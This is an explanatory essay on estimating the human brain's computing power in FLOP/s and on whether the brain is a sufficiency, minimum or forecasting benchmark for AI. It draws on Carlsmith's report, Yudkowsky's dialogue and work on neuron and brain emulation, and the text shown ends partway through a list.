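# Is the human brain a good benchmark for machine intelligence? Parallel computation, evolutionary design and the comparison of computing power

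## Brains, computers and what it means to use one as a benchmark for the other

A brain-compute estimate is a figure for how many arithmetic operations per second would be enough for a computer with the right software to do what a human brain does. Such estimates are nearly as old as electronic computers. The mathematician John von Neumann, whose design from the 1940s still underlies most computers, made a related estimate in 1958 by multiplying about 14 bits per second for each nerve cell by ten billion cells. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, lists more than a dozen later attempts. Some estimators, notably the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, compared their figures with the growth of computing power to predict when machines would reach human ability.

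People use the brain as a benchmark for machine intelligence because no theory gives the amount of computing that intelligence requires, and the brain is a working example. Critics object on two grounds. First, neurons are slow and the brain relies on an enormous number of them working at once, so a count of their operations may overstate the computing required. Second, natural selection built the brain without foresight, so a competent designer might need much less computing.

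### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell specialised for receiving and sending signals. Branches called dendrites collect the incoming signals, and a long fibre called the axon carries the outgoing ones. Pumps in the cell's membrane maintain different concentrations of charged atoms inside and outside the cell, which produces a voltage across the membrane. When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charge flows in, and a brief electrical pulse called a spike travels down the axon.

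The axon ends in synapses, its junctions with other neurons. A spike arriving at a synapse can release chemicals that cross a thin gap and raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage. The size of this effect is the synapse's weight. Weights change with activity, and most neuroscientists believe these changes are the basis of learning and memory.

A neuron looks a little like a switch because it either fires or does not. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts built a mathematical theory on that likeness in 1943, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces artificial neural networks back to it. But real neurons also exchange chemicals that drift through the surrounding tissue, some pass current directly to their neighbours, and the brain's non-neuronal cells send signals too.

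The usual count of 86 billion neurons comes from a 2009 study of four male brains. In *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024), Goriely showed that the 95% confidence interval for the average from that sample runs from 73 to 99 billion. A second laboratory used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women and got an interval of 61 to 73 billion. Roberto Lent, who led the second group, still defended the usual number in a reply, *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025), in which he stressed how hard post-mortem work on human brains is. This disagreement matters little for a benchmark that nobody can state to better than a factor of ten, and the number of synapses matters more. Carlsmith reports 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron and 10^14 to 10^15 in all, a factor of ten of uncertainty that doesn't include the uncertainty about what a synapse computes.

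Firing rates need more care because a neuron's maximum rate is far above its average. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016), in *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*, stimulated neurons in slices of brain tissue to measure their maximum rates. The fast-spiking human neurons reached a sustained 338 spikes per second and a momentary rate of 453. Almost no neurons in a living brain fire that fast. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimates that the average human neuron fires 0.1 to 2 times per second. Electrode recordings are broadly consistent with this estimate. The review *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain* gives 0.1 to 1.4 spikes per second as typical for the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, though some studies found 4 to 7.

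Neurons fire slowly on average largely because each spike takes energy. After a spike, a neuron has to pump charged atoms back across its membrane, and the whole brain runs on 15 to 25 watts, according to *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* (2019). Carlsmith cites a calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Recorded averages may also be too high, because electrodes tend to miss neurons that seldom fire. An estimate that multiplies the number of synapses by a neuron's maximum firing rate can therefore be hundreds of times larger than one that uses the average rate.

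Spikes also travel slowly. Van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain*, studied 74 epilepsy patients who had electrodes on the surface of the brain for medical reasons. They stimulated one spot and timed the response at another. In adults, signals travelled at 3 to 6 metres per second along long fibre bundles and 2 to 3 along short ones, roughly the speeds of cyclists and joggers. The response typically came 20 to 30 milliseconds after the stimulation. A few axons are much faster. Romero-Santiago, Yáñez-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *White matter conduction in the human brain is mostly slow*, found a large majority of slow connections and a few fast ones in the four bundles they measured.

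### Clock rates, and work done in series or in parallel

A processor's circuits advance one step with each tick of a clock, a regular electrical signal. The clock in an ordinary computer ticks three to five billion times a second. Four billion ticks a second is ten million times a neuron's rate of four hundred spikes a second. The neurobiologist Liqun Luo reaches the same ratio in Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (2018) by comparing a personal computer's ten billion additions per second with a maximum of about a thousand basic operations per second for neurons. Signals also travel faster in a cable than in a neuron, at more than half the speed of light.

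The computer is also more precise. A 32-bit number can take about four billion values. Luo estimates that the nervous system represents most quantities with a precision of one part in a hundred at best, because biological signals are noisy.

Yet a professional tennis player can return a 160-mile-per-hour serve, which requires following the ball, moving to the right place and swinging the racket within a few hundred milliseconds. Luo attributes this to parallelism. Each neuron receives signals from about a thousand others and sends signals to about as many, whereas a transistor has three terminals. Light from the ball excites many retinal cells at once, and after only two or three synapses, separate circuits working in parallel extract the ball's position, direction and speed. Averaging the signals of a hundred neurons that carry the same information also reduces noise, improving precision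 tenfold.

Serial computation does one operation at a time, and parallel computation does many at once. Suppose a machine has to add up 1,024 numbers. With one adder, it must do 1,023 additions in a row. With 512 adders, it can add the numbers in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. The total work, or the number of operations, is 1,023 additions either way. But the serial depth, the longest chain of operations in which each must wait for the one before, falls from 1,023 to ten.

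Some jobs can't be split up this way. If each entry in a long table gives the location of the next entry to read, following a thousand entries takes a thousand lookups in sequence. Extra processors don't help, because each location is unknown until the previous lookup finishes, unless they look up everything in advance, which takes much more work. The brain and the computer differ here by degree. Signals in the brain also pass through stages in sequence, from eye to cortex to spinal cord, and the chips that run AI also do thousands of operations in parallel.

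### Counting operations

Computer scientists usually measure heavy numerical work in floating-point operations. A floating-point number consists of some digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step on two such numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measures the total number of steps in a computation, and FLOP/s measures how many a machine performs per second. In 2020 a V100, a chip then common in AI work, cost about $10,000 and performed about 10^14 FLOP/s.

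Brains do not do floating-point arithmetic, so any estimate of their computing power in FLOP/s depends on how their activity is converted into FLOPs, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out. One could count a single FLOP for each occasion on which a neuron could fire, or as many as it takes to model the cell in detail. Carlsmith avoids part of this difficulty by asking how much computing power a computer would need to perform the brain's tasks, without settling how the brain itself performs them. Carlsmith considers answers from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible.

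FLOP/s also doesn't measure two other things a computer needs, which are memory and memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can move stored data to the units that compute on it. When Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, storing the strengths of all the synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have that much memory, so the program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith's estimates assume that memory and bandwidth are adequate, so a computer with enough FLOP/s may still lack the memory or bandwidth it needs.

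Training an AI model is also different from running it. In training, a computer runs the model on many examples and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Running the model means applying those numbers to a new case. Training can take far more computation. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture, but its training took about 10^19, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go, played 4.9 million games against itself in training. Estimates of the brain's compute are estimates for running, so they don't directly measure training compute, the total FLOP used to make a model. The comparison is also awkward because a brain keeps learning while it runs.

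### Three uses of one number

Carlsmith uses a bridge analogy to explain what the brain figure can establish. Someone wants to build a bridge across a river and wonders whether the bricks at hand are enough. Only one such bridge exists, so the builder counts its bricks. If there are 100,000, then 100,000 bricks are enough. The builder still doesn't know the smallest number that would work, having studied one example without working out the limits of bridge-building.

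Used in this way, the brain is a sufficiency benchmark, meaning evidence that a certain amount of computing is enough. Let F be the brain-compute estimate and M the smallest number of FLOP/s with which any program could do the brain's work. The sufficiency claim is that M is no larger than F. This claim is about what is possible in principle, so it holds even if nobody ever discovers the program. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* uses the brain this way, adopting Carlsmith's preferred figure of 10^15 FLOP/s to estimate how many digital minds the world's computers could support.

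A minimum benchmark makes the opposite claim, that M is no smaller than F, so less computing than F would not be enough. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, comes close to this. It starts from the same 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10^22 FLOP over a year, and raises the figure to 10^24 FLOP per year as the minimum needed to run an AI on the hardest tasks. *GATE* justifies the increase on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient, though it allows for an uncertainty of a factor of 100 either way. Anyone who thinks the brain is a wasteful design would have lowered the figure instead.

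Carlsmith does describe one way the brain's example could indicate the minimum. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser on the project, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and also occupy most of the brain. If such tasks exist, the brain uses little more computation than they require, and F is a fair guide to M.

The forecasting benchmark uses the figure to predict when machines will reach human ability. Besides F and M, this requires R, the amount of computing engineers would need at a given date, given what they then know about building AI. R can never be below M, but it can be far above F while knowledge is poor, and it falls as knowledge grows. Machines reach human ability when the available hardware meets R. A forecaster who predicts human-level machines when hardware reaches F therefore assumes that R will be close to F at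 that time. Moravec and Kurzweil both saw that software might lag behind hardware, but each gave further arguments that it would not lag by much.

People often ask what computer is "equivalent" to a brain, but Carlsmith thinks the question has no single answer. Similarly, one can ask how many bricks it would take to build a bridge that carries the same traffic as a steel one, but no number of bricks is equivalent to the steel bridge itself.

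### The argument from parallelism

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, put both objections into an imaginary conversation, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). In it, a character named Eliezer debates versions of Moravec and other forecasters across several decades. He claims that a mind as capable as a human one could run on fewer operations per second than a brain usefully performs. His first reason is as follows.

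1. Neurons are slow. A typical one can manage perhaps 200 spikes a second, and by a rule of thumb in neuroscience, the 100-step rule, the brain completes a perceptual task in no more than about 100 steps in sequence. A chip can take billions of steps in sequence every second.
2. The brain makes up for slow parts with massive parallelism.
3. Conversion is cheap in only one direction. A machine that does 1,000 operations in a row each second can do the work of 1,000 units that each do one. A thousand slow units cannot in general do the work of the fast machine, because some operations must wait for the results of others.
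4. Some tasks are therefore far more expensive on slow parallel hardware than on fast serial hardware, and general intelligence includes such tasks.
5. Hence a skilled builder with fast serial hardware could match the brain using fewer operations per second, and the brain's own count overstates the work that its tasks require.

The character Eliezer illustrates the point with a spreadsheet. Someone who had to build one on a computer running at 100 steps a second might need a billion processing cores just to look up data quickly enough. Counting the activity of all those cores would give an enormous number, even though a spreadsheet does not require an enormous amount of computation. The dialogue offers no separate proof that intelligence is like the spreadsheet in this way. Eliezer thinks a clear thinker should find the conclusion obvious.

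He makes a similar point about noise. Precise components can easily imitate imprecise ones, but imprecise components need a lot of hardware to imitate precise ones. Neurons could add two 16-bit numbers exactly, for example, but they would need more synapses to do it than a chip needs transistors.

### The argument from evolution

Eliezer's other reason is that "biology is simply not that efficient", especially at complicated things it took up recently. With its background assumptions filled in, the argument runs:

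1. Natural selection built the brain. It preserves variants that happen to work and cannot plan ahead.
2. A process of this kind approaches the best possible design only under special conditions, such as strong pressure on one component over an immense time. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's chemical fuel, has had more than 1.5 billion years and may be close to 100% efficient. The brain's computation, by the dialogue's figure, is about half a million times less efficient than physics allows.
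3. The brain's methods for general intelligence are complicated and are much younger than neurons.
4. Human designers can plan ahead, and their knowledge accumulates.
5. Hence there are designs that do what the brain does with much less computing.

Eliezer estimates that the brain's software is less than 1% as efficient as the theoretical maximum, even before counting any savings from serial speed.

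### Which uses the arguments threaten

Under both conclusions, M is smaller than F, which contradicts the minimum benchmark. If either argument is sound, we cannot infer from the brain's computing power that a machine with less must fall short of human ability. GATE's upward adjustment would also lose its justification, at least to the extent that it depends on the brain being hard to beat.

Wasteful design does not weaken the sufficiency benchmark. If a wasteful bridge stands, its number of bricks is enough, and the more wasteful it is, the larger the margin. Challenging the sufficiency claim would require arguing that F is too low, perhaps because the estimate misses something neurons do.

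For forecasts, removing the floor means that machines could match people before hardware reaches F, but it does not show that they will, because R depends on what engineers know. The dialogue's Moravec uses evolution's blindness to support his forecast. If "a blind alien god with zero foresight" stumbled on general intelligence with ten trillion operations per second, he says, people with the same computing power should not find it so hard to achieve. Eliezer answers that, by this reasoning, the supercomputers of 1988 should have been better at matching the vision and agility of spiders.

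His main complaint about forecasting doesn't depend on either argument. He notes that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because machines and brains use energy too differently. He expects them to use computation just as differently.

Late in the dialogue, a character standing for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker for which Carlsmith wrote, questions whether Eliezer's position is consistent. The character argues that if a machine built like the brain would work, a brain-based forecast gives at least a soft upper limit on how long AI will take. But if ignorance could make AI require far more computing power than the brain, such a forecast is not predictably too late. Eliezer grants that there is "some justice" in this and splits his claim in two: biological estimates reveal very little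 about when AI will arrive, and he has other grounds for expecting it sooner than the forecasters do.

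## How the brain's computing power is estimated

The arguments from parallelism and from evolution both compare F, the estimate of the brain's computing power, with M, the least computing power needed to do the same work. Nobody can measure F directly, so researchers either add up what the brain's parts do or find a computer program that does the job of one part and scale up from there. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reports that published estimates span 16 orders of magnitude, from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s.

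Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and sorted the approaches to estimating the brain's computing power into four methods. The mechanistic method adds up the computation done by the brain's parts, and the functional method scales up from an estimate for one part. The limit method uses a law of physics to calculate the maximum number of operations the brain's energy supply could power. The communication method infers computing power from how fast the brain moves information. Carlsmith gives the most weight to the mechanistic method.

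### Counting spikes at synapses

The mechanistic method estimates how many operations it would take to run a computer model with just enough detail to do what the brain does. Simulating all the chemistry inside cells would take an impractical amount of computation. Carlsmith leaves most of it out, because a process inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only by changing the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model neuron can therefore do a real neuron's job if it responds to incoming signals with the right outgoing ones, even if nothing inside it resembles a cell.

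Neurons signal mainly through spikes. Multiplying the number of synapses by the average firing rate gives the number of spikes that reach synapses each second. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 0.1 to 1 spike a second, the result is 10^13 to 10^15. Carlsmith's top rate of one spike a second is lower than AI Impacts' two. He relies on Lennie's energy calculation, which gives an average of 0.94 spikes a second for the cortex even when spikes are assumed to use little energy. Some of the experts he spoke to use rates as high as 10, which would raise the top of the range tenfold.

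The simplest estimate is that each spike arriving at a synapse requires one FLOP. A program can represent the arrival by adding the synapse's weight to a running total that stands for the receiving neuron's voltage. It doesn't have to multiply, because a spike either happens or doesn't. The addition can also be less precise than a standard FLOP, which uses 32 bits. Carlsmith cites a study that found at least 4.7 bits of information at a synapse, and he guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough.

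His high figure is 100 FLOP. A spike's effect on the receiving neuron is spread over time, since channels in the membrane take a while to open and close, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgets 40 FLOP per spike to follow this. Carlsmith adds a cushion for whatever else he may have missed. The two ends of the range are then:

- 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s
- 10^15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 10^17 FLOP/s

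Multiplying the midpoints of the input ranges, taken on a logarithmic scale, gives 10^15. The lowest and highest estimates differ by four orders of magnitude, of which the synapse count contributes one, the firing rate one, and the amount of computation per spike two. Better anatomy and better recordings could therefore remove at most half of the uncertainty, since the rest depends on what a synapse computes.

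This sum includes no computation for a synapse while no spike is arriving. Many brain simulations, however, update every synapse at every time step. With steps of a millisecond, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, so even at one FLOP per update the estimate starts at the top of Carlsmith's range. Carlsmith treats the idle updates as an inefficiency that better engineering could remove. That seems right for a synapse whose weight stays fixed, since the update only adds zero, but it is less clearly right if a quiet synapse is also changing slowly in ways that matter for learning.

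### Firing, learning and the brain's other signals

A model must also calculate when each neuron fires. The brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but neurons fire so seldom that a program checking each one every millisecond makes a thousand or more checks per spike, which cancels the saving in computation. The amount of computation then depends on how elaborate the neuron model is. Carlsmith works out three cases for 10^11 neurons.

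| Model of a neuron | Cost for one neuron | Cost for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 FLOP every 10 milliseconds | 10^13 FLOP/s |
| Izhikevich's spiking model | 13 FLOP every millisecond | about 10^15 FLOP/s |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model without dendrites | 120 FLOP every tenth of a millisecond | about 10^17 FLOP/s |

The Hodgkin–Huxley model uses a set of equations to describe how different charged atoms flow through a neuron's membrane. Izhikevich's model has only two equations but reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons. Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model already involves more computation than the brain's tasks require, and he uses it for his upper estimate. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that a program could also reduce the computation by collecting a neuron's inputs over a period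 of time and then calculating all its spikes at once.

The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate, because nobody knows what rule the brain uses to change the strength of its synapses. A simple rule that strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the usual way of training artificial networks, requires a backward pass through the network that takes about as much computation as running it forward, so learning by that method would roughly double the total. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, which keeps his estimate within the same range, but he counts learning among his largest uncertainties. He also notes that, by Lennie's figures, ordinary signalling uses over half of the neocortex's energy, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else. He gives this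 only a little weight, because a process that uses very little energy can still take a lot of arithmetic to model.

The brain also uses signals that don't pass through ordinary synapses. Some neurons release large molecules that drift through the tissue and act on whole groups of cells. These molecules are important to how the brain works, but they act slowly, and releasing a single packet of them may take about 400 spikes. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, and by one estimate each uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron. Carlsmith expects such signals to add little to the total computation needed, because he thinks slow, imprecise or infrequent processes usually take little computation to imitate, however much the brain depends on them. He admits that this is a rule of thumb, and that some slow processes might involve so many interacting quantities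 that the rule fails.

### Scaling up from the retina

The functional method avoids most of these questions about cells. Moravec, who built robots that could see, applied it to the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About 100 million receptor cells in the retina respond to light. The retina processes their signals and sends the results out of the eye through the optic nerve, which is made up of the axons of about a million ganglion cells.

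Moravec assumed that each ganglion cell detects an edge or a movement in one patch of the scene. In his experience, a robot's vision program needed about 100 calculations for each detection. He allowed ten detections a second, since people can't tell separate images apart much faster than that. A million cells times 100 calculations times ten detections a second comes to 10^9 calculations a second for the retina.

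By Moravec's figures, the brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina. He rounded this ratio to 100,000 and estimated 10^14 calculations a second for the whole brain. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the Moravec of 1988 uses 10^13 (ten trillion), the result a factor of 10,000 would give.

Computing power does not necessarily scale with weight. Carlsmith also scales up from the retina by number of neurons, which gives 10^12 to 10^13, and by number of synapses, which gives 10^14 to 10^15. Moravec defended weight and volume, arguing that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, so counting them overstates the retina's share of the brain. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg replied that the brain and retina differ too much in structure to be compared by volume, and preferred the neuron count. The choice between their methods changes the estimate by a factor of ten to a hundred.

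The starting figure is also open to question. Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be, adjusts to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day, and suppresses vision while the eye is jumping. Two research groups have since trained artificial neural networks to predict the spikes of ganglion cells, one in salamanders and the other in primates. Carlsmith estimates that such networks would need 10^13 or 10^14 FLOP/s to cover the whole human retina, 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

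Carlsmith doubts that the functions Moravec left out could account for so large a difference. One of his own comparisons suggests that much of it arises because predicting a cell's exact spikes takes more computation than extracting the information they carry. The salamander network uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to process a black-and-white image of 50 by 50 pixels. An efficient image classifier, run ten times a second on a much larger colour image, uses about half as much and identifies what is in the picture, which presumably involves finding the edges.

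### Comparing image classifiers with the visual cortex

A second estimate by the functional method compares the visual cortex, which processes input from the eyes, with EfficientNet-B2, a classifier that sorts pictures into a thousand categories. The classifier uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture, and the right category is among its top five guesses 95% of the time, which is roughly how well a person does. People can recognise about ten images a second, and the classifier needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to match that speed.

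To estimate the whole brain's computing power from the classifier's, Carlsmith has to assume what share of the visual cortex's work the classifier does and how much more computing it would need to be as reliable as a person. In his middle case, the classifier does 1% of the work and would need 100 times the computing, or 10^12 FLOP/s, to fully match human performance. He puts the visual cortex at 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, so 1% of it is between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the brain. Dividing 10^12 by those fractions gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Varying his assumptions in both directions widens the range to between 10^13 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

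The assumptions are close to guesses, as he acknowledges. He suspects that asking what fraction of the visual cortex a classifier automates may make no more sense than asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond to the mouse's own movements as well as to what it sees, so "vision" does not fully describe what the tissue does.

Some evidence supports the comparison. Networks trained only to classify pictures predict about half of the explainable variation in how neurons in monkeys' visual areas fire. They also contain units that detect lines and edges, much as cells in the primary visual cortex do. Carlsmith uses the comparison as a loose check on the mechanistic range. To get an estimate well above 10^17, he would have to assume that matching even 1% of the primary visual cortex takes about a thousand times as much computation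 as the classifier uses. This is possible, but the evidence doesn't require it.

Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about future technology, made similar comparisons with other programs. He estimated that a speech-recognition system using 10^9 FLOP/s did at least 0.1% of the brain's work, which implies at most 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. His comparison with a translation system gives about 10^13. From several such cases he concluded, according to AI Impacts, that computers with 10^15 FLOP/s exceed the brain's basic capacity. All these comparisons give too low an estimate if the program does the task less well than a person, or if the task uses less of the brain than assumed.

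### What Carlsmith concludes

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that a computer with 10^15 FLOP/s could match the brain at its tasks if it had the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. People who quote 10^15 FLOP/s as the brain's computing power seldom mention that, under these estimates, the chance that the requirement lies between the two figures, a millionfold range, could be almost 50%.

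He gives several other reasons to treat the numbers with caution. His training is in philosophy, he had no representative sample of neuroscientists, and he suspects that those who agreed to talk to him lean towards low estimates. He found that experts' views depended heavily on where they placed the burden of proof. Some start from a simple model that has worked and ask for evidence that the brain needs more, while others start from the complexity of the cell and want evidence before they leave anything out. Neither side has the data to settle the question, and several experts said that opinions on it, sometimes including their own, depend a good deal on gut feeling and the tradition in which a person trained.

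When he wrote, ordinary laboratories could already reach his central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s with ten V100 chips, which cost about $100,000 in all. But if each synapse's weight takes up one byte, storing 10^14 to 10^15 weights would have required 3,000 to 30,000 of these chips, at a cost of $30 million to $300 million. Counting only FLOP/s therefore makes the brain look much cheaper to match than it would be on that hardware.

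### What counts as an operation

Many published estimates of the brain's computing power aren't independent, although they appear to be, because they use the same method. The most common method, which Carlsmith uses, multiplies the number of synapses by their firing rate and by some unit of computing. Its results range from about 10^12 to 10^17, and Carlsmith attributes the differences mostly to the synapse counts and firing rates that people choose. If the method is wrong, all the estimates that use it are wrong too.

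The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 1998 estimate shows how much the result depends on the inputs. He assumed 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second at each synapse, and 5 bits per signal, and arrived at about 10^17 operations per second. With the same number of synapses, but one spike per second and one operation per spike, the answer would have been 5 × 10^14. Most of the difference comes from the firing rate, and 100 signals per second now looks far too high. The remaining factor of five comes from counting each bit as an operation, which is a choice of units rather than a property of the brain.

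Other researchers count different parts. The philosopher Paul Thagard counted proteins as processors and got 10^21 calculations a second. Jack Tuszynski, a physicist, counted changes of state in microtubules, which are part of the cell's skeleton, and also got 10^21. Nobody has shown that the brain uses proteins or microtubules as processors, and these calculations don't test whether it does.

Carlsmith uses the V100, a chip whose workings are understood, to show how counting the wrong parts can distort an estimate. The chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors, and its clock ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate its computing power at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The true figure is about 10^14 FLOP/s. The estimate is about 200,000 times too high because each useful operation takes many transistors.

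Studying the brain's parts more closely may not fix this. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording simulated an old microprocessor, the 6502, and studied it with standard methods from neuroscience. They could observe and alter every component, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain, but the methods still failed to give a meaningful description of how the chip processes information. If the brain uses many synapses for each useful operation, as a chip uses many transistors for each FLOP, then even the mechanistic range is far too high. The estimate can also be too low if the parts being counted each do complicated work.

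### Emulating the brain, and how much detail it takes

The highest estimates are mostly for a more demanding task, whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain's workings into a computer. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power this would take at different levels of detail. A model that averages over populations of neurons would take 10^15 FLOP/s. Modelling individual spikes would take 10^18, the electrical behaviour of different parts of each cell 10^22, and the cell's chemistry 10^25. Tracking the random behaviour of single molecules would take 10^43.

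Participants at a workshop on the subject leaned towards an estimate between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP per second, though Carlsmith notes that people who attend such a workshop are not a random sample. He also thinks the 10^18 figure doesn't fit the method used for the rest of the list, because the inputs for that figure, 10^15 synapses updated a thousand times a second at 10 FLOP each, multiply to 10^19.

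*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) explains why emulation requires so much by distinguishing it from simulation. A simulation only has to give the same outputs as the original, while an emulation must also produce them through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would contain the memory or report that it was missing.

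Carlsmith asks only about performance on tasks, so in these terms he needs a simulation. Emulation estimates would therefore be evidence against his lower figures only if the brain's tasks were impossible without the extra detail, and nobody knows whether they are. Zanichelli and colleagues list the question of which biological details are necessary among the central unsolved problems of their field.

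Zanichelli and colleagues report that by 2025 a single graphics chip could run a model of an insect's entire nervous system, and that large clusters of such chips had run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, with simplified neurons. For brains the size of a mammal's, the researchers identify memory and the speed of the connections between chips as the main hardware limits, ahead of processing power.

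A more basic limit is the lack of data. To set a model's parameters properly, researchers need both a map of an animal's neural connections and recordings of activity from the same animal's neurons, and they rarely have both. The roundworm *C. elegans* shows that more computing power does little to help. It has only 302 neurons, and any modern computer has enough FLOP/s to simulate them, on all but the most extreme views of what a neuron does. Biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, no simulated worm behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. By 2025, models with simulated bodies reproduced particular behaviours.

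### How much one neuron computes

David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London provided evidence for one of those more extreme views in a 2021 paper, an earlier version of which Carlsmith discusses. They asked how large an artificial network must be to imitate a single neuron. They fed random patterns of synaptic input to a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex with a large tree of dendrites. They then trained networks to predict the model cell's voltage and spikes, millisecond by millisecond.

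Small networks failed, and the one that succeeded had seven layers with 128 channels each. It accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage. The researchers then removed from the cell model the effects of NMDA receptors, which let in an amount of current that depends on the voltage already present. Without those effects, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough, so the difficulty came mainly from these receptors in the dendrites.

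Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network does about ten million multiplications and as many additions to simulate each millisecond of the cell's activity, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Simulating 10^11 neurons this way would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. His central estimate for the whole brain is 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron. If every neuron really needs a network of that size, his estimate is about two million times too low.

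There are reasons to think it doesn't. The researchers describe the network's size as an upper bound, since a smaller one might do as well. They also tried to match the neuron's exact voltage and the timing of every spike, but the rest of the brain may respond only to something coarser, such as how often the cell fires. And the network imitated a computer model of a neuron, which may be more or less complicated than a real neuron.

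Other work on dendrites suggests that simulating them takes much less computation. In 2003, Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues used networks to imitate a detailed model of a different pyramidal cell. A one-layer network explained 82% of the variation in the model's responses, and a two-layer network explained 94%. The second layer need not add much computation. Carlsmith considers a cell with 1,000 inputs. Adding them up and applying one further operation to the sum, which itself takes 10 FLOP, requires 1,010 FLOP in total. Sorting the inputs into ten branches, each with its own sum and its own extra operation, and then combining the results requires 1,120 FLOP. The second cell can compute more interesting things with 11% more arithmetic. The increase is larger if a program has to recompute every branch each millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived. A hundred branches could then multiply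 the computation for a neuron by a hundred. Carlsmith regards dendrites as probably the largest uncertainty in how much computation firing decisions require.

A deeper problem is that simulating a system can take far more computing than the system itself does. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but which nobody would try to use as a supercomputer. In locusts, a neuron that helps the insect escape approaching objects has complicated electrical behaviour in its dendrites and cell body, but biologists think the overall result is to take a logarithm, add and multiply. A program could do those calculations directly. In the stomachs of crabs and their relatives, about 30 neurons produce the rhythms that drive the muscles. Simulations show that very different settings of the neurons and synapses produce almost the same rhythm, so a program could produce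 it without copying any particular set of them.

Eve Marder, who studies the crab circuit, points out that its biological details help it move smoothly from one rhythm to another as conditions change, which most computer models of it can't do. A detail that seems unnecessary during one task may be essential in another. The circuits biologists already understand may also be the simple ones, which would make them a poor guide to the cortex.

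Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a test of whether the complexity is useful. If a cortical neuron is as capable as a seven-layer network, it should be possible to teach a living neuron a task that such a network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high estimates. Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

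For now, the computing power needed to imitate neurons is best read as evidence of how much would be enough to match the brain. If a network reproduces everything about a neuron that other cells respond to, then enough such networks, connected in the right way, could do the brain's work, and 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s would be enough to run them. The experiment can't show that a machine needs that much. A high figure therefore doesn't help anyone using the brain as a minimum benchmark, because it may reflect how awkward neurons are to describe in arithmetic.

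### Four meanings of "equivalent"

Carlsmith found that people mean at least four different things by the number of FLOP/s equivalent to a brain, so even a complete understanding of neurons would not give us a single number.

**M is the least computing that could do the brain's tasks by any method.** It is a definite number once someone has specified the tasks, but, as with the bridge, it cannot be found by counting the parts of one example.

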